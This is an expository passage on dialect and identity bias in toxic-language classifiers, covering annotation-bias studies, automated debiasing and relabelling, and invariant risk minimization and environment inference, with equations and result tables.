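African American English (AAE) is a variety of English common among, but not limited to, African Americans. *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) takes its dialect labels from a model that Blodgett, Green and O'Connor published in 2016. That model learned from about 60 million tweets with known locations, linking words to the racial make-up of the neighbourhoods where people posted them. It gives each new tweet a probability of being in AAE or in "white-aligned" English. The group label is therefore inferred from vocabulary and geography, not from anything the tweet's author has said about themselves.

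Sap and colleagues applied it to two collections labelled by crowd workers. In a set of 24,783 tweets, the probability of AAE had a correlation of 0.42 with the label "offensive". In another set of 99,996 tweets, its correlation with "abusive" was 0.35. Dropping the tweets that contained any one word left almost all of the correlations intact, so a few conspicuous words cannot explain the pattern.

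They then trained a neural network on each collection. Among tweets that annotators had not labelled offensive, the network trained on the smaller set labelled 46.3% of AAE tweets offensive, compared with 9.0% of white-aligned tweets. On the larger set, the corresponding rates for "abusive" were 26.0% and 4.5%. Overall accuracy would not have revealed the problem. On the smaller set, it was higher for AAE (94.3%) than for white-aligned English (87.5%), probably because annotators had labelled so many AAE tweets offensive that predicting "offensive" was usually right.

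Both networks also flagged AAE more often in tweets that nobody had labelled for toxicity. Across 56 million tweets, the first network gave "offensive" an average probability of 38.7% for AAE and 18.5% for white-aligned English. A further test used self-reported race instead of inferred dialect, on 5.4 million tweets from survey participants. The average was 20.0% for the 374 African American participants and 13.5% for the 3,184 white ones. The smaller ratio is unsurprising, since many African Americans do not always write in AAE. These comparisons show bias only if tweets by the two groups are equally offensive on average, which Sap and colleagues state as an assumption.

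Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, checked the result on five datasets, including the two above. They trained a logistic regression classifier on each and applied it to tweets by users who wrote mostly in "black-aligned" or "white-aligned" language according to the same dialect model. The table gives one class from each dataset.

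| Training tweets | Annotators | Predicted class | Black-aligned tweets | White-aligned tweets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16,849 | Researchers | Sexism | 8.3% | 4.8% |
| 6,909 | Feminist and anti-racism activists | Sexism | 2.3% | 1.2% |
| 24,783 | Crowd workers | Offensive | 17.3% | 6.5% |
| 20,360 | Researchers | Harassment | 3.2% | 2.3% |
| 91,951 | Crowd workers | Abusive | 17.8% | 8.0% |

Davidson and colleagues compared 11 undesirable classes across the collections. The rate was higher for black-aligned tweets in nine, lower in one and about equal in one. The extra collections vary in quality. Sap and colleagues warn that two users wrote 70% of the sexist tweets in the 16,849-tweet set. Still, the disparity appeared with a different type of classifier and with several kinds of annotators. It appeared even when activists labelled the tweets, although Davidson and colleagues did not compare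 activists' and crowd workers' labels for the same tweets.

Part of the disparity comes from differences in vocabulary. A racial term that many African Americans use casually appeared in 2.25% of black-aligned tweets and 0.15% of white-aligned ones. Davidson and colleagues repeated the comparison using only tweets containing this term. Most gaps shrank, and a few reversed. The classifier trained on 24,783 tweets predicted hate speech for 57.8% of the black-aligned tweets and 64.5% of the white-aligned ones, though it still called more of the black-aligned tweets offensive. Among tweets containing a common sexist term, however, the classifier trained on 91,951 tweets predicted hate speech for 7.4% of black-aligned tweets and 2.7% of white-aligned ones. Matching on one word leaves many other differences between the tweets, and Davidson and colleagues had no correct toxicity labels for them,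 so they could not rule out that some of the disparity reflects real differences in content.

### Telling annotators the likely dialect

To test whether the labels were biased, Sap and colleagues varied what they told annotators about each tweet. They took 1,351 tweets from the two labelled collections, balanced across dialects and toxicity classes, and gathered five ratings per tweet in each of three conditions. The 110 workers in the control condition saw only the text. Another 143 also saw the tweet's inferred dialect, and 81 also saw the author's likely race, which the researchers inferred from the dialect. Workers judged whether each tweet offended them and whether it could offend anyone.

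| Information shown with an AAE tweet | "Yes", offensive to anyone | "Yes", offensive to me |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.5% | 26.9% |
| Likely dialect | 33.1% | 23.2% |
| Author's likely race | 30.1% | 18.0% |

Both kinds of information significantly lowered annotators' ratings of how offensive a tweet could be to anyone. Only the information about race significantly affected their ratings of how offensive it was to themselves. The text of the tweets did not change, so the ratings depended partly on what annotators knew about the author.

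The experiment does not isolate the effect of that knowledge, because the instructions in the two informed conditions also explained that certain words are harmless in AAE or when Black people use them. Workers may have followed this hint, or they may have wanted to avoid seeming prejudiced, as Sap and colleagues acknowledge. About three quarters of the workers identified as white, and the experiment did not establish which ratings AAE speakers would consider correct. *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection* (2022), a survey of the field, warns that such priming can reinforce annotators' prejudices.

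### When the recorded label is wrong

With negation, researchers can usually trust the labels of individual pairs, and the problem is how often each kind of pair occurs. Dixon and colleagues' remedy also relied on correct labels, and nearly all the passages they added were harmless, as labelled. Dialect is harder because the individual labels may be wrong, and wrong more often for one group.

In an invented example, 100 of every 1,000 tweets in each dialect are offensive. Annotators label all of these as offensive, but they also mislabel 30% of the harmless AAE tweets and 5% of the harmless white-aligned tweets as offensive.

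| True label | Recorded label | AAE | White-aligned English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive | Offensive | 100 | 100 |
| Harmless | Offensive | 270 | 45 |
| Harmless | Harmless | 630 | 855 |

Suppose also that the errors follow particular expressions, such as the suffix "-ass", so that a classifier can learn them. A classifier that reproduces the recorded labels exactly scores 100% in all four groups formed by dialect and recorded label, yet it wrongly flags 30% of harmless AAE tweets. A classifier that always predicts the true label matches the recorded label on only 100 of the 370 AAE tweets recorded as offensive, or 27%. Worst-group accuracy is therefore higher for the biased classifier than for the correct one, and Group DRO trains towards the biased one.

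Sampling the same number of tweets from each group removes the correlation between dialect and the recorded label, but 73% of the AAE tweets labeled offensive are still harmless, so the network continues to learn that the expressions in them are offensive. Invariant rationalization, which looks for words whose link with the label is stable across environments, also takes the recorded label as given. It therefore does not remove the effect of a mistake that annotators make in every environment.

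Wrong labels in the test data also distort measurements of bias. Sap and colleagues found that a network flagged 46.3% of the AAE tweets that annotators had not called offensive. But a harmless tweet that both the annotators and the network called offensive counted as a correct prediction, so the true false positive rate may have been higher.

This analysis assumes that a true label exists, but whether a tweet is offensive can depend on its author and audience. *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021) shows that annotators' beliefs also affect their judgements. The same difficulty affects any model that learns from human ratings, including the reward models used to train chatbots. The calculation above still works if people who know the dialect would often overrule the recorded label.

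*Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2020) points out that classifiers may learn and amplify a link between AAE and abuse even from perfect annotations. If selection bias produced the link, dialect would be an ordinary spurious cue, and balancing could help. Davidson and colleagues suspect that selection bias also occurred, because some of the keywords researchers used to find abusive tweets are common in AAE.

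### Automated debiasing and relabelling

Zhou, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection*, tested whether methods that had worked on language-understanding tasks such as natural language inference would remove these biases. They removed the spam from the larger of the two collections Sap and colleagues had studied, leaving 32,000 toxic and 54,000 non-toxic tweets. Their classifier was RoBERTa-large.

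One method, LearnedMixin, resembles product-of-experts training. Its bias-only model took as input either counts of listed words or the tweet's dialect probabilities. The other methods kept a third of the training tweets, selected by how easily a classifier learned them.

An ordinarily trained classifier was 94.2% accurate but flagged about 65% of the tweets that contained swear words and that annotators had called harmless. LearnedMixin with swear words as the known bias reduced this rate considerably, but accuracy fell to 89.7%, and it flagged 14.0% of tweets with harmless identity terms, up from 10.2%. Filtering weakened the link between words and labels in the data but did not reliably weaken it in the classifier. In the subset of tweets that were hardest to learn, the correlation between swear words and toxicity was 0.58, down from 0.67, but the rate at which harmless tweets with swear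 words were flagged fell only slightly.

Dialect bias was especially hard to remove. After either kind of debiasing, classifiers still flagged AAE disproportionately, and reducing the dialect bias did not reduce their tendency to flag tweets by Black authors more than tweets by white authors. We would expect this if part of the bias lies in the labels. LearnedMixin discourages the main model from using the dialect probability, but it still trains the model to match each recorded label, and other features of the tweet can help the model do so.

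Zhou and colleagues therefore tried changing the labels. They gave the language model GPT-3 a few examples of AAE sentences rewritten in white-aligned English, then had it rewrite tweets labelled toxic. If a toxicity classifier classified the rewritten version as non-toxic, they relabelled the original tweet as non-toxic. A classifier trained on the relabelled data showed less dialectal and racial bias, and Zhou and colleagues conclude that relabelling works better than debiasing a model trained on biased labels.

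Relabelling by dialect carries over errors from the models it uses. GPT-3 may soften a real insult while rewriting a tweet, and the correction then marks the abusive tweet as harmless. It may also keep a word that is harmless in AAE, and the classifier can then repeat the annotators' mistake. The procedure only changes toxic labels to non-toxic ones, so it would weaken the link between AAE and toxicity even if many of the changes were wrong. A fall in measured bias therefore cannot show that the new labels are more accurate. Testing their accuracy would require people who know the dialect to judge a sample of the changed tweets. Zhou and colleagues present the method as a proof of concept.

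### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

At least one widely used classifier still shows the dialect gap. Ghimire (2025), in *How AI Fails*, tested toxic-bert, a BERT model trained on comments from an earlier public toxicity challenge. He used the dialect probabilities from Blodgett, Green and O'Connor's data to select 10,000 AAE tweets and 10,000 in Standard American English. The average toxicity score was 0.279 for AAE and 0.148 for Standard American English, a ratio of 1.9. The ratio for "identity hate" was 8.7, but both averages were low, at 0.046 and 0.005. Ghimire assumed that all 20,000 tweets were harmless and did not match them for content, so part of the gap may reflect real differences. Identity terms also affected scores. A sentence about a man pointing a gun at a woman scored 0.68 when the man was Christian and 0.90 when he was Muslim.

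Toxic-bert predates today's guard models, which are language models trained to detect harmful text. Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, report that classifiers label AAE as offensive up to twice as often as other English. That figure comes from 2019 experiments by Sap and colleagues, so it doesn't show how newer models behave. Sabadin and colleagues also report that four moderation systems recognized only 18% to 40% of harmless uses of reclaimed slurs, a result from HateCheck, a 2021 test suite.

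Their own experiment covered five open systems, including two current multilingual guard models, in eleven languages. It tested whether each system could match an individual native speaker at distinguishing harmful messages from harmless ones with similar wording. The systems fell short in 51 of the 55 combinations of system and language. More capable systems did better in nine languages but stayed near chance in Arabic and in Hindi written in Latin script, so the gap between the best- and worst-served languages grew. Current guard models thus still confuse wording with harm, more so in some languages than in others. However, the experiment compared languages and did not measure whether these models treat AAE differently from other varieties of English.

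## Invariant risk minimization on comments with a reversed correlation

Invariant risk minimization (IRM) needs training data from environments that differ in how strong the cue is, but unlike Group DRO, it doesn't need a record of which texts contain the cue. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) explain the idea in *Invariant Risk Minimization* with photographs of cows and camels. Most of the cows stand in green pastures, so a classifier may learn to recognize grass instead of cows. But if 80% of the cows are on grass in photographs from one country and 90% in photographs from another, the difference is evidence that the link between cows and grass is unstable. Researchers usually shuffle such collections together before training, which removes this evidence.

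### From a two-level problem to a penalty

IRM treats a classifier as two parts. A representation Φ turns a text into features, and a final classifier *w* turns the features into a prediction. If *R*ᵉ is the average loss in environment *e*, IRM solves

$$\min_{\Phi,\, w} \; \sum_{e} R^e(w \circ \Phi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad w \in \arg\min_{\bar{w}} R^e(\bar{w} \circ \Phi) \;\text{ for every } e$$

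The problem has two levels because the constraint is a minimization. The final classifier *w* must be optimal for the given features in every training environment. For the usual losses, this means the expected label given the features must be the same in every environment. A representation that keeps an unstable cue violates this constraint because the best weight on the cue differs between environments.

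Enforcing the constraint exactly would mean retraining a final classifier in every environment whenever Φ changes. Arjovsky and colleagues replace the constraint with a penalty that measures how far *w* is from optimal in each environment. They base the penalty on the gradient of the loss with respect to *w*. For a convex loss, this gradient is zero exactly when *w* is optimal, and it changes smoothly as Φ shrinks the cue. The distance between *w* and the environment's best classifier is a worse measure. When Φ shrinks the cue almost to nothing, the best classifier gives it an enormous weight to compensate, so the distance grows very large just before the cue disappears.

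The gradient penalty has a loophole of its own. Multiplying all the features by a small number and dividing *w* by the same number leaves every prediction unchanged but drives the penalty towards zero. Arjovsky and colleagues close the loophole by fixing *w*. They show that for linear classifiers a single number is enough, and they set it to 1, so Φ now produces the prediction itself. The resulting method is called IRMv1:

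$$\min_{\Phi} \; \sum_{e} \left[ R^e(\Phi) + \lambda \left( \frac{d}{dw} R^e(w \cdot \Phi) \Big|_{w=1} \right)^{2} \right]$$

The derivative measures whether scaling all the classifier's scores up or down would reduce the loss in environment *e*. The constant λ sets the strength of the penalty, and λ = 0 gives ERM.

### The penalty on an identity cue

Adragna and colleagues tested IRMv1 on CivilComments, using environments they built. In each, half of the comments are toxic and half mention a chosen identity, but the correlation between toxicity and mentioning the identity varies across environments. The last column of the table gives the accuracy of a rule that labels a comment toxic whenever it mentions the identity.

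| Environment | Toxic, with mention | Non-toxic, with mention | Toxic, without | Non-toxic, without | Accuracy of the cue alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training 1 | 40% | 10% | 10% | 40% | 80% |
| Training 2 | 45% | 5% | 5% | 45% | 90% |
| Test | 5% | 45% | 45% | 5% | 10% |

Consider a classifier that uses only the mention. Its score, the logarithm of the predicted odds of toxicity, is *s* for comments with the mention and −*s* for the others. The best *s* is ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39 in the first training environment and ln(0.9/0.1) = 2.20 in the second, so no single value suits both. If the mention and the label disagree in a fraction *p* of comments, the derivative in the penalty is

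$$s \left( \frac{1}{1 + e^{-s}} - (1 - p) \right)$$

ERM on the pooled data gives *s* = 1.73, a predicted probability of 0.85. The derivative is then +0.087 in the first environment and −0.087 in the second. Smaller scores would lower the loss in the first and larger scores would lower it in the second, but the two effects cancel in the pooled loss. IRMv1 adds the squares of the derivatives, which gives 0.015. At λ = 100, the lowest value that Adragna and colleagues considered, the penalty is 1.5. Using the cue lowers the summed loss by only 0.54, so the total of loss and penalty is lower when the classifier ignores it.

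Gradient descent may still fail to get there. The sum of the squared derivatives is zero at *s* = 0, rises to about 0.036 near *s* = 0.8 and falls to 0.014 near *s* = 1.65. With a large λ, a classifier that already relies on the cue can therefore get stuck at the second low point. Arjovsky and colleagues acknowledge that the result depends on where training starts.

A stable feature incurs no penalty. If some wording agrees with the label in 75% of comments in both environments, its best score is ln 3 = 1.10 in both, so both derivatives are zero at that score. Arjovsky and colleagues created this situation in Colored MNIST, a task that uses images of handwritten digits. The shape of the digit agreed with the label 75% of the time. Its color agreed 80% and 90% of the time in the two training environments and 10% in the test environment. Over ten runs, a network trained by ERM classified 17.1%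 of the test images correctly, and one trained with IRMv1 classified 66.9% correctly. A network that saw the images without color classified 73.0% correctly.

### Results on comments

The mention of an identity is harder for a classifier to detect than a color, because a comment about Muslims may discuss a country's politics or wish readers a happy Eid. Adragna and colleagues used Sentence-BERT, a pretrained model, to represent the meaning of each comment as a list of numbers, and trained a logistic regression on these numbers. They chose a simple classifier because they expected it to learn the cue more readily and so gain more from IRM. Their ERM and IRM classifiers had the same design but different training objectives.

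To compare errors between comments with and without the mention, they used the equalized-odds gap. Let *A* be 1 if a comment mentions the identity and 0 otherwise. FPR is again the false positive rate, and FNR is the share of toxic comments that the classifier misses. The gap is

$$\tfrac{1}{2} \left| \text{FPR}_{A=0} - \text{FPR}_{A=1} \right| + \tfrac{1}{2} \left| \text{FNR}_{A=0} - \text{FNR}_{A=1} \right|$$

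The gap is zero for a classifier whose error rates do not depend on the mention and 100 points for one that uses only the mention. It is measured in the test environment, and the table gives averages over ten runs. "Neurodiverse" covers mental illness and intellectual or learning disabilities.

| Identity | Training environments, ERM | Training environments, IRM | Test accuracy, ERM | Test accuracy, IRM | Gap, ERM | Gap, IRM |
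|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 85.3% | 80.6% | 48.2% | 58.1% | 49.6 | 29.8 |
| Muslim | 84.7% | 81.1% | 48.6% | 57.0% | 48.8 | 32.5 |
| LGBTQ | 84.4% | 78.7% | 55.7% | 60.5% | 38.2 | 23.6 |
| Neurodiverse | 83.0% | 80.3% | 63.0% | 62.5% | 26.9 | 25.0 |

Accuracy in the training environments was measured on held-out comments. The environments mix the same kinds of comments in different proportions, so the figures for Black identity also imply how often each classifier was right when the mention agreed with the label and when it disagreed. These rates are about 93% and 43% for ERM, and about 85% and 55% for IRM. The difference between the two rates, about 50 points for ERM and 30 for IRM, matches the reported equalized-odds gaps.

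IRM thus reduced the classifier's reliance on the cue, but much of it remained. To estimate how well a classifier could do without the cue, Adragna and colleagues trained one on comments that mention no identity, and it scored 80.3%. For Black identity, IRM closed about three tenths of the gap between ERM's accuracy and that score. IRM's accuracy of 58.1% is also only eight points better than guessing, since half of the test comments are toxic.

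Adragna and colleagues also report the difference in flagging rate between comments that mention the identity and comments that don't. The difference fell from 10.3 to 2.4 points for Black identity and rose from 2.3 to 4.3 points for LGBTQ identity. This measure is a poor guide here because a perfect classifier would flag 10% of the test comments that mention the identity and 90% of the others, a difference of 80 points.

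The experiment's design limits its practical lesson. Building the environments required an identity label for every comment, so the experiment did not benefit from IRM's main advantage, and Group DRO could have used the same labels. Adragna and colleagues also did not test natural environments such as internet forums.

They also tuned both methods using the test environment. They drew 50 random combinations of settings, discarded those that overfitted the training data, and kept the one with the highest combined accuracy on the training and test environments. Arjovsky and colleagues had likewise used test results to tune IRM. Tuning on held-out comments from the training environments would have been misleading, because the cue alone gives 85% accuracy on them on average, more than the 80.3% estimated for a classifier without it. The reported gains therefore show what IRM can achieve when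 the researcher already knows something about the reversed data.

### Identity given explicitly, and comment length

IRM's gain on the test comments does not prove that it reduced reliance on the identity. To check, Adragna and colleagues added a number to each comment's representation to indicate whether the comment mentioned the identity. This addition should make a classifier do worse on the test comments if it relies on the identity, and should have no effect if it doesn't.

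| Identity | ERM, text only | ERM, identity added | IRM, text only | IRM, identity added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 48.2% | 38.8% | 58.1% | 56.0% |
| Muslim | 48.6% | 40.2% | 57.0% | 55.5% |
| LGBTQ | 55.7% | 41.3% | 60.5% | 58.4% |
| Neurodiverse | 63.0% | 47.0% | 62.5% | 56.8% |

ERM lost between 8 and 16 points, and IRM lost between 1.5 and 6. The comparison also suggests why IRM had not helped with neurodiverse identity. ERM lost the most on this identity, which would make sense if the text representation had conveyed it too poorly for ERM to exploit. Once the identity was explicit, IRM led by almost ten points.

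Adragna and colleagues concluded that the stable feature IRM had found was probably the length of the comment. They represented each comment by either the sum or the average of its words' FastText vectors. The sum and the average point in the same direction, but the sum tends to be larger for longer comments, so only the sum carries information about length. The identity was again explicit, and the results are averages over the four identities.

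| Representation | Training environments, ERM | Training environments, IRM | Test, ERM | Test, IRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of word vectors | 84.5% | 80.0% | 56.5% | 62.3% |
| Average of word vectors | 85.1% | 50.0% | 12.0% | 50.0% |

With averaged vectors, ERM scored little above the 10% that a classifier using only the identity would get, and IRM did no better than guessing. One would expect these results if length were the only stable feature available to the classifier.

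But the evidence is indirect. An averaged vector still reflects the words of the comment, including any insults, so it is surprising that ERM learned almost nothing else from it. Scale is another possible explanation. The sum for a 50-word comment is 50 times as large as the average, and the classifiers were trained with a penalty on large weights, which makes small inputs harder to use. The main experiments used Sentence-BERT, which also averages over the words, so the finding about summed vectors may not apply to them. A classifier given only the length, or a test on comments of equal length, would test the role of length more directly.

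If length was the feature IRM used, then IRM worked as designed but still relied on a feature that does not make a comment toxic. Length predicted toxicity about equally well in both training environments, so the penalty did not discourage its use. Adragna and colleagues note that length would be less useful on Twitter, which limits how long posts can be. Removing the reliance on length would take training environments in which the link between length and toxicity also varies.

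### Invariant rationalization

IRM constrains a list of numbers, so it is hard to tell what the classifier kept. Invariant rationalization instead constrains a selection of words. Chuang, Gao and colleagues (2021), in *Mitigating Biases in Toxic Language Detection through Invariant Rationalization*, applied this method to the tweets that Zhou and colleagues had used to test automated debiasing.

The method trains three networks. A generator masks most of a tweet and leaves a selection *Z*, called the rationale. One predictor sees only *Z*, and another sees *Z* and the tweet's environment. If *L*ᵢ is the loss of the first predictor and *L*ₑ that of the second, the generator minimizes

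$$L_i + L_{\text{reg}} + \lambda_{\text{diff}} \cdot \max(0, \; L_i - L_e)$$

The middle term keeps the rationale to about a fifth of the tweet and favours unbroken stretches of text. The last term applies when knowing the environment improves the prediction, which means the selected words relate to the label differently in different environments. It serves the same purpose as IRM's constraint but compares two losses instead of computing a gradient.

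Chuang and colleagues trained two versions. For the first, they used a word list to divide tweets into four environments: those with harmless identity terms, offensive identity terms, swear words, or none of these. For the second, they inferred four dialect environments with the dialect model of Blodgett, Green and O'Connor. They fine-tuned RoBERTa-base three times for each method. The table gives the percentage of tweets labelled harmless that each version flagged.

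| Method | Harmless identity terms | Swear words | African American English | F1 on all tweets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 8.4 | 63.4 | 16.9 | 91.7 |
| Deleting the listed words | 18.3 | 61.7 | 18.7 | 90.9 |
| Rationalization, word-list environments | 3.4 | 61.1 | 19.6 | 91.0 |
| Rationalization, dialect environments | 3.4 | 57.9 | 14.0 | 91.0 |

Both versions flagged fewer harmless tweets with identity terms than ordinary training did, while deleting the listed words more than doubled the rate. For harmless tweets in African American English, the word-list version flagged more than ordinary training did, but the dialect version flagged fewer. For offensive identity terms, the rate fell from 81.0% to 76.2% and 71.4% with the two versions, but these percentages are consistent with only about 14 test tweets.

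On tweets with harmless identity terms, F1 fell from 90.1 to between 85 and 86 even though there were fewer false alarms, so the classifier must have missed more toxic tweets. In some of the examples Chuang and colleagues show, the generator removed the offensive words, and the predictor then classified a toxic tweet as harmless.

It is also unclear whether the invariance term caused the improvement. Suppose the generator removes "Muslim" from a tweet. The environment still reveals that the tweet contained an identity term, and if such tweets are more often toxic, the second predictor can use this to outperform the first. The penalty then pushes the generator to restore the word, because the environment adds little when both predictors receive the word. So when the listed words define the environments, the penalty can encourage the generator to keep them. Model selection may also have contributed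 to the improvement. For rationalization, Chuang and colleagues chose, from the versions saved during training whose validation F1 was within 3% of the best, the one that flagged the fewest harmless tweets.

### Objections to IRM with known environments

*The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) analyzes a model in which each example has stable features and *d*ₑ unstable ones, and the average values of the unstable features for each label change with the environment. The paper proves that if the features combine linearly, IRM finds the best invariant classifier only when there are more than *d*ₑ training environments. With *d*ₑ or fewer, some combination of unstable features has the same best weight in every training environment. A classifier that uses this combination satisfies IRM's constraint and has a lower training loss than the invariant one,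 so IRM selects it.

The environments that Adragna and colleagues use differ only in the link between one identity and toxicity, so two environments may be enough. Real forums would also differ in slang, topics and moderation, so they could require many more.

Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a nonlinear classifier that uses only stable features near the training environments and all features elsewhere. Its penalty is tiny because almost all training examples fall in the region where it uses only stable features. In a distant test environment with reversed correlations, it behaves like ERM and gets almost everything wrong. The proof shows that such a classifier exists and scores well, but not that training would find it. The proof also relies on environments that barely overlap. In Colored MNIST and the CivilComments experiment, the training and test environments contain the same kinds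 of examples in different proportions, so this failure is less of a concern there.

*Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella and colleagues, 2021) shows a different weakness that appears even with complete overlap and unlimited data. Its example uses two features, each equal to +1 or −1. The stable feature disagrees with the label in 10% of examples. The cue disagrees with the label in 20% of examples in one training environment, 25% in the other, and 90% at test time. Kamath and colleagues compared the average squared-error loss of three classifiers in the test environment.

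| Classifier | Test loss |
|---|---|
| Exact IRM | 0.18 |
| ERM | 0.28 |
| IRMv1 with a very large λ | 0.38 |

IRMv1 relies on the cue more than ERM does here. Its penalty only asks whether multiplying all the scores by one factor would reduce the loss, and a classifier can pass this test in every environment even though changing the weight on the cue alone would help. Let *a* be the score when both features are +1, let *b* be the score when the stable feature is +1 and the cue is −1, and let opposite inputs get opposite scores. If the stable feature disagrees with the label at rate α, a classifier that uses the cue can have zero penalty in every environment only if

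$$a + b = \frac{1}{1 - 2\alpha}$$

together with a second condition that fixes the individual values. For α = 0.1, the sum is 1.25 and IRMv1 picks *a* = 0.956 and *b* = 0.294, whereas a classifier that ignored the cue would have *a* = *b*. Solving the same equations for other values of α shows that these false solutions exist only when α is below about 0.15.

IRMv1 is therefore at risk of this failure when the stable feature is very accurate. In Colored MNIST, α is 0.25. In the toxicity experiment, the 80.3% ceiling suggests a value near 0.2, although that experiment used a different loss and many features. The pattern also appears in a text version of Colored MNIST, for which Choe, Ham and Park (2020) made the punctuation at the end of film reviews a cue for their sentiment. *Meta-Learned Invariant Risk Minimization* (2021) reports that IRMv1 came close to the best possible result when 25%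 of the labels were flipped at random, but fell well behind the paper's modified method when none were flipped. When Kamath and colleagues trained neural networks on a version of Colored MNIST with the rates that produce the failure, IRMv1 did about as well as ERM, so the failure was milder in practice.

Kamath and colleagues also found that IRM is sensitive to sampling noise. With α at 25% and three environments, if the rates shift by half a percentage point or less, the only classifier with exactly zero penalty is one that scores every example zero. A moderate λ tolerates more noise, but there is no established way to choose it. *The Missing Invariance Principle Found* (2022) reports a similar collapse. With one of the paper's two training procedures, IRMv1 had a loss of 0.69 (ln 2) on all three classification tasks, the same as giving both labels a probability of 50%. With the other procedure,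 IRMv1's test losses on two versions of Colored MNIST were 0.69 and 0.47. A modified objective, MRI-v1, lowered them to 0.64 and 0.29.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), both co-authors of the original IRM paper, compared nine training methods on seven image datasets in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*. They trained 45,900 networks and found that carefully implemented ERM matched or beat the best published results. They also argued that a method is incomplete without a rule for choosing its settings, and that tuning on the test environment is not a valid way to benchmark it. This objection applies directly to the tuning in the toxicity experiment. The comparison is less relevant to spurious cues in text because it included no text, and because in every dataset except Colored MNIST the environments changed how the images looked but probably not the relation between image and label.

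### Language models

*Invariant Language Modeling* (2021) proposed applying IRM to language models, with the main body of the network as Φ and the layer that predicts words as *w*. *Learning from Mistakes* (2026) uses the same division to interpret training on incorrect chains of reasoning, treating each category of error as an environment. It uses IRM to explain why varied mistakes might help, and its result does not test the IRMv1 penalty.

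Cheng et al. (2026) write in *Invariant Gradient Alignment for Robust Reasoning Distillation* that invariance methods were designed mainly for images and tables, and that nobody had adapted them to text generation with LoRA, which fine-tunes a small set of added parameters. They describe V-REx, which penalizes differences in loss between environments, as more stable than IRM in practice. But Rosenfeld and colleagues extend their negative results on IRM to alternatives of this kind.

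Grunenwald and colleagues examine IRM on several types of shortcut in text classification. Whether IRM can remove a cue depends partly on the cue's origin. If workers in every environment followed the same instructions and wrote "never" into their contradictions equally often, the word would look like a stable feature. An identity cue from selection may vary between forums, but IRM can use that variation only if the data include each comment's forum. Otherwise, researchers have to infer the environments.

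## Inferring environments from a trained model's mistakes

Many text datasets don't record the environments, such as the forum where each comment appeared. *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning* (Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel, 2021) proposed EIIL, which infers the environments from the training data. EIIL takes an ordinarily trained classifier, called the reference model, and searches for the split of the data that most violates invariance for that classifier. It then trains a new classifier on the split, using a method such as IRM or Group DRO.

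### How EIIL splits the data

The first step is to train the reference model, usually by ERM, and freeze it. In the second step, each training example *i* gets a number *q*ᵢ between 0 and 1, the probability that it belongs to the first of two environments. These numbers start at random values. Let *d*ᵢ be the derivative used in the IRMv1 penalty, computed for a single example: the rate at which the example's loss changes when all the reference model's scores grow by a common factor. With *N* examples, EIIL adjusts the *q*ᵢ to maximize

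$$\frac{1}{N} \left| \sum_i q_i \, d_i \right| + \frac{1}{N} \left| \sum_i (1 - q_i) \, d_i \right|$$

EIIL keeps the classifier fixed and changes the environments to make the IRM penalty large, whereas IRM keeps the environments fixed and changes the classifier to make the penalty small. In the third step, EIIL assigns each example to an environment at random with probability *q*ᵢ and trains a classifier from scratch on the result. Creager and colleagues also tried alternating between updates to the environments and the classifier, but this did not help.

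For a task with two labels, the best split separates the examples that the reference model classifies correctly from those it gets wrong. *d*ᵢ is negative for the correctly classified examples, because larger scores would lower their loss, and positive for the others. Positive and negative terms in the same environment cancel, so the objective is largest when one environment holds all the negative terms and the other all the positive ones.

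If the reference model relies only on the cue, it is right exactly when the cue and the label agree. In Adragna and colleagues' two training environments, the identity mention agrees with the toxicity label in 80% and 90% of comments. For an ERM classifier that uses only the mention, *d*ᵢ is −0.26 when mention and label agree and +1.47 when they disagree. The objective is 0.087 for the original environments and 0.44 for the split by agreement, about five times as much.

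Creager and colleagues prove a similar result with a different measure, the sufficiency gap. For a reference model with output *S*, it is the average of

$$\left| \, P(y = 1 \mid S, e_1) - P(y = 1 \mid S, e_2) \, \right|$$

over the examples. In the original environments, the two probabilities differ by 0.1 both with and without the mention, so the gap is 0.1. After a split by agreement, every comment with the mention is toxic in one environment and none is in the other. The gap is then 1, the largest possible value. A new classifier that uses the mention can't be optimal in both environments, whereas a feature whose errors are unrelated to the cue's errors predicts the label equally well in both. Inferred environments can therefore be more useful than natural ones. On Colored MNIST, which has the same 80% and 90% rates, IRM reached a test accuracy of 65.5% with the original environments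 and 68.4% with those from EIIL.

The split also changes how much weight each example gets. IRM averages the loss within each environment, so examples in a small environment, such as the reference model's few mistakes, get more weight. Creager and colleagues measured this effect on census data in which the relationship of race and sex to income was reversed between training and test. EIIL scored 79.8% on the test data. With the extra weight but no IRM penalty, it scored 69.2%, while IRM on random environments scored 17.6%. Much of the gain therefore came from giving the mistakes more weight, which simpler methods do without an invariance penalty.

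### The CivilComments result

Optimizing a separate assignment for every training comment in CivilComments-WILDS is slow, so Creager and colleagues instead sorted examples into bins by the reference model's score and separated the two labels within each bin. The model scores all the examples in a bin about equally, so separating them by label produces the largest possible gap. A confident model's scores fall into only two bins, one for each predicted label, and the procedure can put the errors in one environment and the correct predictions in the other. They consistently saw this split in trials on CivilComments, so they divided the comments by whether the reference model was wrong. They then trained DistilBERT on the two parts with Group DRO.

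| Training | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 92.0% | 61.6% |
| EIIL with Group DRO | 90.5% | 67.0% |
| Group DRO with true identity labels | 89.0% | 69.8% |

EIIL appears to recover about two thirds of the gain that true labels provide. The standard deviation of worst-group accuracy was 2.4 points for both Group DRO versions, so the difference between them is uncertain. The version with true labels used only two environments: comments that mention any of the eight identities and comments that mention none. Finer divisions by identity gave no significant improvement.

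EIIL still used group labels for tuning. Creager and colleagues chose the settings for all three methods by worst-group accuracy on the group-labelled validation data. For EIIL, these settings included the reference model's learning rate and optimizer. They describe the results as optimistic because most applications would have no such validation data.

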